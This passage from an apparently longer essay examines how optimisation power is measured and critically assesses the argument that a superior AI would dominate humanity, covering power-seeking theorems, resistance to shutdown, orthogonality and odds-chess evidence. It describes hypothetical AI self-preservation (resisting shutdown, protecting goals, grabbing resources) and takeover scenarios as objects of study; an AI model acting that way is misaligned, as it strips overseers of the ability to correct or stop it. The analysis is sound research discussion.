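The claim that there is no maximum is false for any fixed outcome space whose best outcome has some chance of happening anyway. Call the best outcome x*. Whatever outcome x the agent achieves, the outcomes at least as good as x always include x* itself, so their combined probability can't be less than the probability of x*. It follows that

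OP(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x*)

If several outcomes tie for best, P(x*) is their combined probability. With N equally likely outcomes and no ties, the ceiling is log₂ N, so no agent could score more than 3 bits in the earlier table of eight outcomes.

Suppose an agent wants to open a lock that has a million equally likely codes. A random code has a one-in-a-million chance of working, so opening the lock on the first attempt scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. A clerk who has the code written down and a superintelligence that works it out from the wear on the buttons both get this score, and further thought cannot raise it. With no clues and only one attempt, the superintelligence would have the same one-in-a-million chance as a random guess.

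Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed similar cases. In one, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, and so has far more optimisation power than Einstein. In another, an AI's only goal is to make sure that a particular coin doesn't land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived. It scores slightly less than 1 bit, because an ordinary toss would have avoided heads about half the time.

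Some programs have already reached the limit of optimisation power for their task. Another commenter described the program that plays provably correct draughts as the most powerful possible optimiser for that game from its usual starting position, though not the most efficient. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence would give more credit to a program that got the same results with less computing.

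### Larger outcome spaces

To score more than 19.9 bits, the agent needs a larger outcome space. Opening twenty such locks, each with its own code, scores about 399 bits. An agent that cares about what it can buy with the contents of a safe has many more outcomes to choose from than open and shut. The lock shows that each task has a maximum score, but the maximum for an open-ended goal may be enormous.

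However, a higher ceiling doesn't always mean a greater achievement. One commenter gave the example of searching for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. Expanding the candidates from all programs under one gigabyte to all programs under ten probably makes no difference to the search, since a sensible searcher starts with the short ones. But if the baseline picks a candidate at random, the expansion raises the score for finding the same program from about 8 billion bits to about 80 billion.

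Repetition also adds bits, as with Deep Blue's wins, so a robot that solves the same puzzle twice doubles its score without becoming more capable.

Some outcome spaces have no highest finite score. Suppose a randomly chosen clock is equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to a minute a day, and its owner always prefers a smaller error. Each halving of the error adds one bit. An error of exactly zero has probability zero under the baseline, so the ceiling formula sets no finite limit.

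| Largest error per day | Optimisation power |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.9 bits |
| 1 millionth of a second | 25.8 bits |
| 1 billionth of a second | 35.8 bits |

An owner who only wants to catch trains gets nearly all the benefit from the first six bits. Optimisation power still has no maximum, but further gains soon stop being worth the effort to that owner. Someone who designs satellite navigation would value the later bits much more, because a clock error of a billionth of a second puts a distance measurement off by about 30 centimetres, which is how far light travels in that time. The score is the same for both of them, so whether the next bit is worth the effort depends on how each uses the clock.

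An infinite score does not have to mean much either. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky's definition made the principle of least action infinitely intelligent. This principle of physics says, roughly, that a moving body takes the path that makes a quantity called the action as small as possible. A path chosen at random from a continuous range has no chance of matching that path exactly, so the formula gives it no finite score. Planets follow such paths without any thought, and doing so gives them no power over anything else.

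### Headroom in three games

A maximum matters less in practice if it is far above human performance. AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's work, calls the gap between human abilities and the best possible ones "headroom" in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). The page compares three games to show how much headroom varies.

Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe, so people are already at the ceiling. They are clearly well below it in chess, where the best machine has been better than the best person since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot once the ball has bounced more than a few times, because its motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny uncertainties about it grow very quickly. The ceiling on planning is therefore low, even for a superintelligence. A machine could still win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away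 from the most chaotic parts of the table, so a low ceiling on one skill doesn't always mean a low ceiling on the result.

Heninger and Johnson list reasons why people expect ample headroom almost everywhere. It would be a suspicious coincidence if human intelligence were close to the greatest possible, and AI systems already beat us at some tasks. Another reason is an old idea, expressed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814, that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the whole future from the present positions of things and the forces acting on them.

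The argument from coincidence is a good one, but it concerns a mind's general ability, not its performance at a given task. Even if human brains are nowhere near the best possible, a person who plays tic-tac-toe correctly can't be beaten. Laplace's idea would imply a lot of room for improvement at any task that depends on prediction if the world were as predictable as he thought, but the pinball example suggests it isn't.

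AI Impacts is interested in headroom partly because it affects who would win if an AI tried to take control from humanity. If people were close to the ceiling in most of the important skills, perhaps with help from specialised AI, they might not be at much of a disadvantage. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a similar argument about tasks with long time horizons, where detailed prediction fails and everyone relies on rules of thumb. The reply is that this could make the gap between people and AI smaller than expected, but doesn't show that it is close to zero. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

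### The mathematics of 2026

Exceeding the best human performance is the clearest way to show that headroom exists, and AI did this repeatedly in mathematics in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took three hours' worth of computing on average. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

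For one of these problems, we can roughly estimate how much improvement is possible. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as n raised to some power, which mathematicians have spent decades trying to lower. Their record was about 2.37, and OpenAI's model reduced it to 2.25. The power can't go below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. The human record was therefore at least 0.12 above the lowest possible power, and the new one is at most 0.25 above it. So far, though, nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

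On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude on the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around, and a subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a point out of it. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The paper's answer is no, and its proof constructs an operator that has none. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and two outside proof-checking programs accepted the main theorems of a computer-readable version. No program checks that this version states the same theorem as the paper, so people have to compare them.

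*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts specialists' earlier attempts at the invariant subspace problem. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer to the problem was yes, but withdrew their proof days later when a gap was found. Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the question for a broader class of spaces in the 1980s, also argued for yes in 2023. A coin toss would have matched Claude's answer of "no" half the time, so the answer alone accounts for only one bit of optimisation. Nearly all the optimisation is in the proof, since very few five-page texts would settle the question. Claude had earlier work to draw on, however. While working on the proof, it read a construction from OpenAI's October results on a related but easier problem.

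With Claude's help, mathematicians also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge had directed the project towards a promising approach, so the result shows how far a person and a machine together can exceed people working alone. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

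Together these results are strong evidence of large headroom in mathematics, but they don't show where the ceiling is. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about nine-tenths of its problems, but a failure after one prompt is weak evidence about what a longer attempt or a better model would achieve.

### Why politics and war may be different

In May 2026, before most of these results, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that AI's most impressive results came from the few areas that suited it. He compared AI developers to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The AI critic Gary Marcus published Newport's remarks in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. OpenAI's October results covered geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, so the objection now has little force within mathematics. It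 is stronger against treating mathematics as a guide to everything else.

Mathematics has precise rules, and a proof is either right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that this lets models learn from their mistakes in a way that "messier domains" do not. A statesman who avoids a war can't rerun the year to test whether a different speech would have worked better. The statement of a mathematical problem also contains everything the solver needs to know about the question, whereas a general has to guess what the enemy has and intends. Nor does a theorem become harder to prove in response to the solver's attempts.

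Failure also does much less harm in mathematics. A model that makes progress on 9% of the problems it tries has had a historic success, because the other attempts use up only computing time. A general who won 9% of his battles would soon lose his army. Even a brilliant plan in politics or war needs money, soldiers, votes or other people's consent to carry out, and a proof requires none of these.

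None of this shows that politicians and generals are close to the limit of what greater intelligence could achieve. Not long ago, many people expected mathematics to be one of the last fields that AI would transform, which is a reason to distrust confident guesses that a field has either a lot or a little room for improvement. The mathematical results leave open how much the outcome of an election or a war depends on anyone's cognitive ability.

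### Limits above the human range

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range", but they don't claim that intelligence is unlimited. They accept that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power.

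*How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives speed as one reason, noting that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If matching one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. This would be a huge advantage in any task where people run out of time to think, but it would make no difference in tic-tac-toe or in guessing a lock's combination with only one try.

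Their other comparison is with chimpanzees. Human intelligence has many limits and is not a single quantity, yet it took people to the Moon and left chimpanzees far behind. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a powerful AI must be safe because its intelligence has a limit. A mind with limited intelligence can still dominate others if it has a large enough advantage in the abilities that decide the contest.

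Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a strong advantage in only one or two dimensions might be decisive, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors as people who turned a relatively small lead in technology and planning into conquest. Large headroom alone doesn't establish this, because the claim is about opponents, and how much a lead is worth depends on the contest. In tic-tac-toe, for example, even a perfect player can't beat a careful child.

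## The argument that greater optimisation power ends in domination

Some writers expect a large enough lead in cognitive ability to decide a contest for control of the world. Their reasoning comes from several authors over about sixty years. One can set it out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind with more optimisation power makes the outcomes it prefers more probable.
2. For most goals, control of resources and freedom from interference are useful.
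3. Machines can greatly exceed humans in cognitive ability.
4. Greater cognitive ability carries over to technology, strategy and persuasion.
5. The machine's advantage would grow faster than others could respond.

Therefore, such a machine would prevail over all opposition.

This conclusion is about domination, which is more than the ability to do great harm. A machine that destroyed both civilisation and itself would cause a catastrophe without dominating anyone.

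### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 comes from Yudkowsky's account of optimisation as steering towards preferred outcomes. The idea that machines could far surpass people is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design even better ones and start an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

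Good's definition compares the machine with any one person. To dominate, the machine would have to beat people who cooperate and have institutions and other machines to help them. Even if Good was right about the intelligence explosion, the argument still needs premises 4 and 5 to conclude that a machine that surpasses any one person would defeat all of us together.

The case for premise 2 owes most to Steve Omohundro, who described a robot that wants only to win at chess (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). The robot has a reason to resist being turned off, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to protect its goal from changes, because it would win fewer games if it stopped caring about chess. More space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts to get them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational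 agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such systems will prefer to acquire resources early, since they can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". That condition leaves open how hard it would be for designers to counteract them.

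Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premises about ability and speed in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They point out that physics permits minds that never eat or sleep, and that can copy themselves and share what each copy learns. They also argue that small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones and compound very quickly.

The conclusion resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises it as a lead in technology and other things large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom thought that a machine with this advantage might use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

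### When winning is part of the definition

If we measure optimisation power by results, Premise 1 is true, but "the stronger optimiser wins" is then close to a tautology and can't explain why anybody wins. Suppose Ann and Ben rank the same 1,000 equally likely outcomes in exactly opposite orders, and the outcome that occurs is Ann's third choice. She scores log₂(1000/3), or about 8.4 bits. The same outcome is Ben's 998th choice, so he scores about 0.003 bits. Ann had more optimisation power than Ben by this measure, but we worked that out from her getting nearly what she wanted.

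The claim would be informative if scores from earlier contests predicted the winners of later ones, but they might not. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no single score for each can predict all three results.

The two meanings of "optimisation power" are easy to confuse. Suppose a kingdom is about to build a fortress on one of 1,024 sites, and its dull king and a brilliant prisoner each have their own ranking of the sites. The king orders his officials to build on his favourite. The prisoner writes an excellent letter arguing for hers, but nobody reads it.

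| | Brilliant prisoner | Dull king |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, prediction and planning | Far above average | Below average |
| Resources | Pencil and paper | Treasury, army and officials |
| Site of the fortress | Her 512th choice | His first choice |
| Optimisation power, measured by the result | 1 bit | 10 bits |

Premise 1 is true in the sense of "optimisation power" in which the king has more than the prisoner, but premise 3 attributes to machines the kind that the prisoner has more of. If an argument used the term for both, we could wrongly infer that the prisoner gets her fortress.

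Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence compares minds at equal resources, so it correctly ranks the prisoner above the king. But it also allows the more intelligent of two agents to lose. If a machine is a thousand times better than a government at using each dollar but has a millionth of the money, we can't tell from its efficiency alone which will prevail.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a sufficiently brilliant prisoner wouldn't stay in prison. She might talk a guard into opening the door, or make herself so useful to the king that he starts taking her advice. A machine might start out better off than she does, since its owners may give it money, computers and authority because it is useful. These possibilities are reasonable, but they depend on what cognitive ability can achieve in the world, which no definition can establish. Nearly all the empirical evidence the argument needs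 is therefore evidence for premises 4 and 5.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, found a different ambiguity in a closely related argument that AI could end human existence. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

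Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. When people say that a superintelligence would escape control, they imagine *general* intelligence, which includes all the abilities of a human mind and more. When they say it could have any goal, they are thinking of *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

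If "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout the argument, one of the premises becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and change them. A machine with general intelligence should be able to do the same, so we can't assume that it would keep a terrible goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might well keep its goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would be dangerous in the way the argument requires. Go programs are already superhuman at the game, but they threaten nobody because they evaluate only positions on the board.

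To show the difference, Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program that worked out that it couldn't win if someone turned it off would be reasoning about more than Go, as the general reasons about more than the battle. People who believe in the danger suppose that the program could realise that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit arbitrary.

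In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could think about whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad in itself. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", it could agree that killing everyone is bad and not care.

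Häggström also explains why reflection would seldom change a final goal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would have to compare the two goals by some standard, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

A paperclip maximiser might change its goal under threat. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine that can read the maximiser's code promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts a new goal, and to destroy every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser then changes its goal because it expects this to result in more paperclips.

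The reply might fail if three claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and it would act on them once it had. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they are all true, but admits that his own argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal.

Häggström seems right that a mind can understand ethics without being moved by it. Human beings show that an intelligent mind can revise its goals, but not that it must, or that more intelligence would lead it to better ones. However, he assumes that his paperclip machine has a single explicit goal. The example shows how such a machine would reason, but it gives little reason to expect real machines to have goals of this kind.

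A machine doesn't need bad goals to dominate. Even one with perfect ethical insight might be able to overcome everyone else, and might believe that it should. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality truly requires us to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on that view would have a reason to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

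The distinction between the soldier and the general is more relevant to domination than the dispute about ethics. A system that finds proofs for problems people give it is doing a soldier's work, however well it does it. To take over the world, it would also have to do a general's work, deciding what kind of conflict it was in and noticing when that changed. Premise 4 assumes that the soldier's ability brings the general's with it, or that developers will produce both.

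### Power in a mathematical model

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised premise 2 in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy has the highest total discounted reward.

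They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

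Suppose that every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. If a state leads to only one place, where the agent must stay forever, the state's power is the average reward there, which is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two such places, it picks the better one, so the state's power is the average of the larger of two rewards, which is 2/3. With three places it is 3/4, and it keeps rising as the number of options grows.

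Turner and colleagues proved that this holds for "most" reward functions, in a particular sense. Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces at least as many versions that favour the state with more options as versions that favour the one with fewer. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moves that keep more options open tend to be optimal.

Shutdown in these models is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent could instead settle permanently in any of 99 other states. If all 100 rewards are different, shutdown gets the highest one in only 1% of the ways of shuffling them among the states. An agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up will therefore avoid shutdown in the other 99%.

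The argument would be another tautology if power just meant whatever helps agents get what they want. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner conceded that an early result about power was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. The later theorems are not tautologies, because a move that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a case in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first is less likely to be optimal.

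A detour can have this effect. For example, a northern road might lead to three destinations, two of which the agent can reach sooner by an eastern road. If only the destinations matter and all three are equally likely to be the best, the northern road offers more options but is the right choice only one time in three.

Later work extended the theorems beyond perfectly optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to systems that learn, and predicts that they will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on. The theorems don't establish whether trained systems do optimise that function.

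### Thorstad's criticism of the theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems don't establish the conclusion people use them to support. An agent can fail to pursue something that would help it achieve its goals, or can pursue it without going to extremes. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI catastrophe would require machines to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

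The word "power" also has a broad meaning in the theorems. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power, in this sense, whenever it puts itself in a better position to save them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce a machine's options by leaving it with fewer agents to deal with.

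Thorstad then uses the same counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the other region still has 99, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 1,000 of every 1,099 shuffles, or 91%. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland without resistance, and the threat would have an easy solution.

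If an intelligent agent would see that all 1,000 states are really the same, then the number of states in a model is a poor guide to behaviour, and we can infer little from shutdown being only one state. This is a strong objection to the theorems. The same difficulty arises when an analyst divides up outcomes to measure optimisation power. A defender of the theorems could reply that power over the real world, unlike the states of Dreamland, opens up many outcomes that differ in ways an agent would care about. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what the agent cares about.

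Shuffling the rewards also doesn't resemble the way an agent gets its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the share of shuffles that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, the 99% in the shutdown example is a share of shuffles, not the probability that a trained machine would resist being turned off.

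Thorstad has less evidence that advanced machines would have acceptable goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it gave sensible moral reasons for refusing. This shows that the model could recognise the problem, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable machine would do when nobody was questioning it.

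The argument for domination can also be made with a weaker premise than the one Thorstad attacks, that most possible machines would seek control of the world. If even one sufficiently capable machine sought control, because of a fault in its training or because its owner told it to, the outcome would depend on whether anyone could stop it.

### Whether a lead becomes decisive

Whether greater optimisation power ends in domination depends partly on how well cognitive ability carries over to strategy. Practice makes people expert only where they get good feedback, according to research reviewed in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters develop expertise, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers do much less well. An analyst may face a different kind of problem each time and never find out whether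 the answer was right. A machine that tried to learn how to defeat governments would face the same difficulty, however fast it thought.

Poor performance by experts doesn't show that nobody could do better, though. In a contest to forecast world events, the best amateurs in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project made more accurate predictions than intelligence analysts with access to classified data. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein group warfare with poker as an activity in which the best moves reliably improve the odds but don't guarantee success. This gives some support to premise 4. But a better poker player relies on playing many hands, and a machine that tried to take over the world might get only one attempt.

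Premise 5 is about timing. As Grace reports, Bostrom found that the leaders of past technological projects were typically a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. How much such a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If their capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is 2¹³, or 8,192, times as capable, even though the rival is improving just as fast.

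This calculation assumes that progress becomes very fast, which depends on how well machines can improve themselves. It also assumes that the rival gains nothing from the leader's work. Grace notes that until an AI contributes most of its own improvement, its progress comes mainly from the rest of the world, which should therefore be improving at a similar rate.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that we can't rule out machines becoming dominant within days or weeks, because nobody has established a meaningful minimum time for this. The lack of an established minimum is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that the time would be short.

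In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the main case against a decisive lead. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. A small group that keeps its invention secret will normally do further research more slowly than everyone else, and so lose its lead. Christiano estimated that a project with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion project, which Christiano noted is still a modest fraction of total output.

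The estimate depends on the project's size, since one with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold jump to reach the same level. A commenter objected that a machine wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world, because it could concentrate on defeating the major armies or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which also takes a large investment in people and equipment. A company that became economically dominant might therefore be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize anyone else's. People responding to a machine don't have to match its abilities if they can cut off its power or take away its computers in time.

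Bostrom's own discussion also shows how much opposition matters. He considered how capable an agent would have to be to take over much of the accessible universe if it was patient, careful about risks to its survival and unopposed. *Superintelligence 8*, another post in Grace's series, reports that the threshold appears to be low, and that human intelligence would be enough. If so, people lack such power largely because they have opponents and don't act as a single agent.

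### A version that could be false

The strongest version of the argument is about cognitive ability rather than optimisation power. In this version, a machine that far surpassed every human organisation on tests of reasoning, prediction and planning that don't count wealth, position or past victories could start with modest resources and acquire enough technology, money and allies to overcome everyone else combined before they stopped it. At least one such machine would also try.

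This version isn't a tautology, because the machine could pass every test and still end up like the prisoner. Supporting it would take several kinds of evidence:

- Tests of cognitive ability, taken before a contest, would have to predict who wins when the two sides have equal resources.
- Gains in ability would have to keep producing better technology, strategy and persuasion at levels far above the human range.
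- The leading machine would have to pull ahead faster than rivals could copy its methods, or governments could detect and disable it.
- Studies of trained systems, as opposed to counts of possible reward functions, would have to show that some of them would seek control over people and persist when people resisted.
- Copies of the machine would have to work for the same side. Grace points out that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity without giving it a decisive advantage, because different people might control them.
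- A lead in ability would have to make up for a large shortage of resources, even against opponents who recognised the threat and cooperated.

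## Whether intelligence can overcome fewer resources and organised opposition

A machine could reason far better than any person and still lack the means to get its way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society much as electricity and the internet did, but they object to treating it like a separate species. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system does tasks, from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They attribute human power to the use of tools, not to raw intelligence. Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, but people can now level a mountain. On this view, the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent because it conflates capability with power.

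Capability and power are distinct, as the example of the dull king and his brilliant prisoner shows. But the distinction doesn't establish how easily capability turns into power, and people needed intelligence to invent the tools.

Some critics add that so-called superintelligence is largely better equipment. A machine with faster processors, more memory and the ability to copy itself would do familiar kinds of thinking more quickly, just as a crane does the same lifting as a person but with more force. This could matter a great deal for policy, because a government can confiscate equipment or buy the same equipment for its own side. It is less comforting once a contest has begun, because a general who thinks no better than the enemy but can work through a year of plans in a few hours still has a large advantage.

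### Chess with missing pieces

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, which sets greater ability against greater resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against the chess engine Stockfish. Titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100 (masters have about 2200), calculated a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish on equal terms. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games of four. Without a rook, it won almost every time, and titotal needed about 50 games to win once.

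When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Players conventionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so titotal started with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. Titotal concluded that a large enough shortage of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. People who assume that a superintelligence would always find a winning plan could have used the same reasoning to predict that Stockfish would win without its queen.

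Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent because it chooses its moves assuming the other player will reply perfectly. A player who is a queen down will lose against perfect replies, and can win only by creating complicated positions in which a fallible opponent will make mistakes. Strong human players do this deliberately when they give odds, but Stockfish doesn't.

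The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that uses the methods of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, have since built versions that specialise in odds games. In an experiment reported in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), Leela with an ordinary search won 35% of its queen-odds games against a fixed opponent when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. The deeper search found better replies for the simulated opponent, so Leela chose moves as if its traps would fail. Joshi changed the search so that the simulated opponent's replies stopped improving after a set number of positions, while Leela's own moves continued to improve. Leela then won 58% of games at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000. In this experiment, examining more positions helped Leela only when its search realistically accounted for the opponent's weaknesses.

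Training made a similar difference. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version that played without a knight by 7 to 3. That December, a version trained to play with a handicap beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, by 9½ to 4½, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Later results varied with the handicap and with how much time the humans had to think.

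| Piece Leela gave up | Human's time per game | Human side | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 13% of 16 games |
| Knight | 10 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 10% of 77 games |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 56% of 8 games |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 32% of 14 games |
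| Rook | 10 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 28% |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, nine of them with master titles | 29% of 31 games |
| Queen | 10 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 94% |

Nakamura was the world's number two when he lost the knight-odds match (The Spectator, *Man and machine*, 2025). He scored two points from 16 games, which was a comparatively good result. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the odds project, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Kaufman also guessed that ten-minute games would be about even for Nakamura. Nakamura did better when Leela gave up a rook, but he still lost, even though he had the first move in eight of the 14 games (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy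 with Leela*, 2025).

Benjamin's results show most clearly how time helps the side with more pieces. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives his record in ten-minute games at knight odds as one win, 14 draws and 62 losses. With an hour, he won the match by 4½ to 3½. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which engines have long handled badly. Eight games are too few to measure his chances precisely, but the rise from 10% to 56% of the available points is large.

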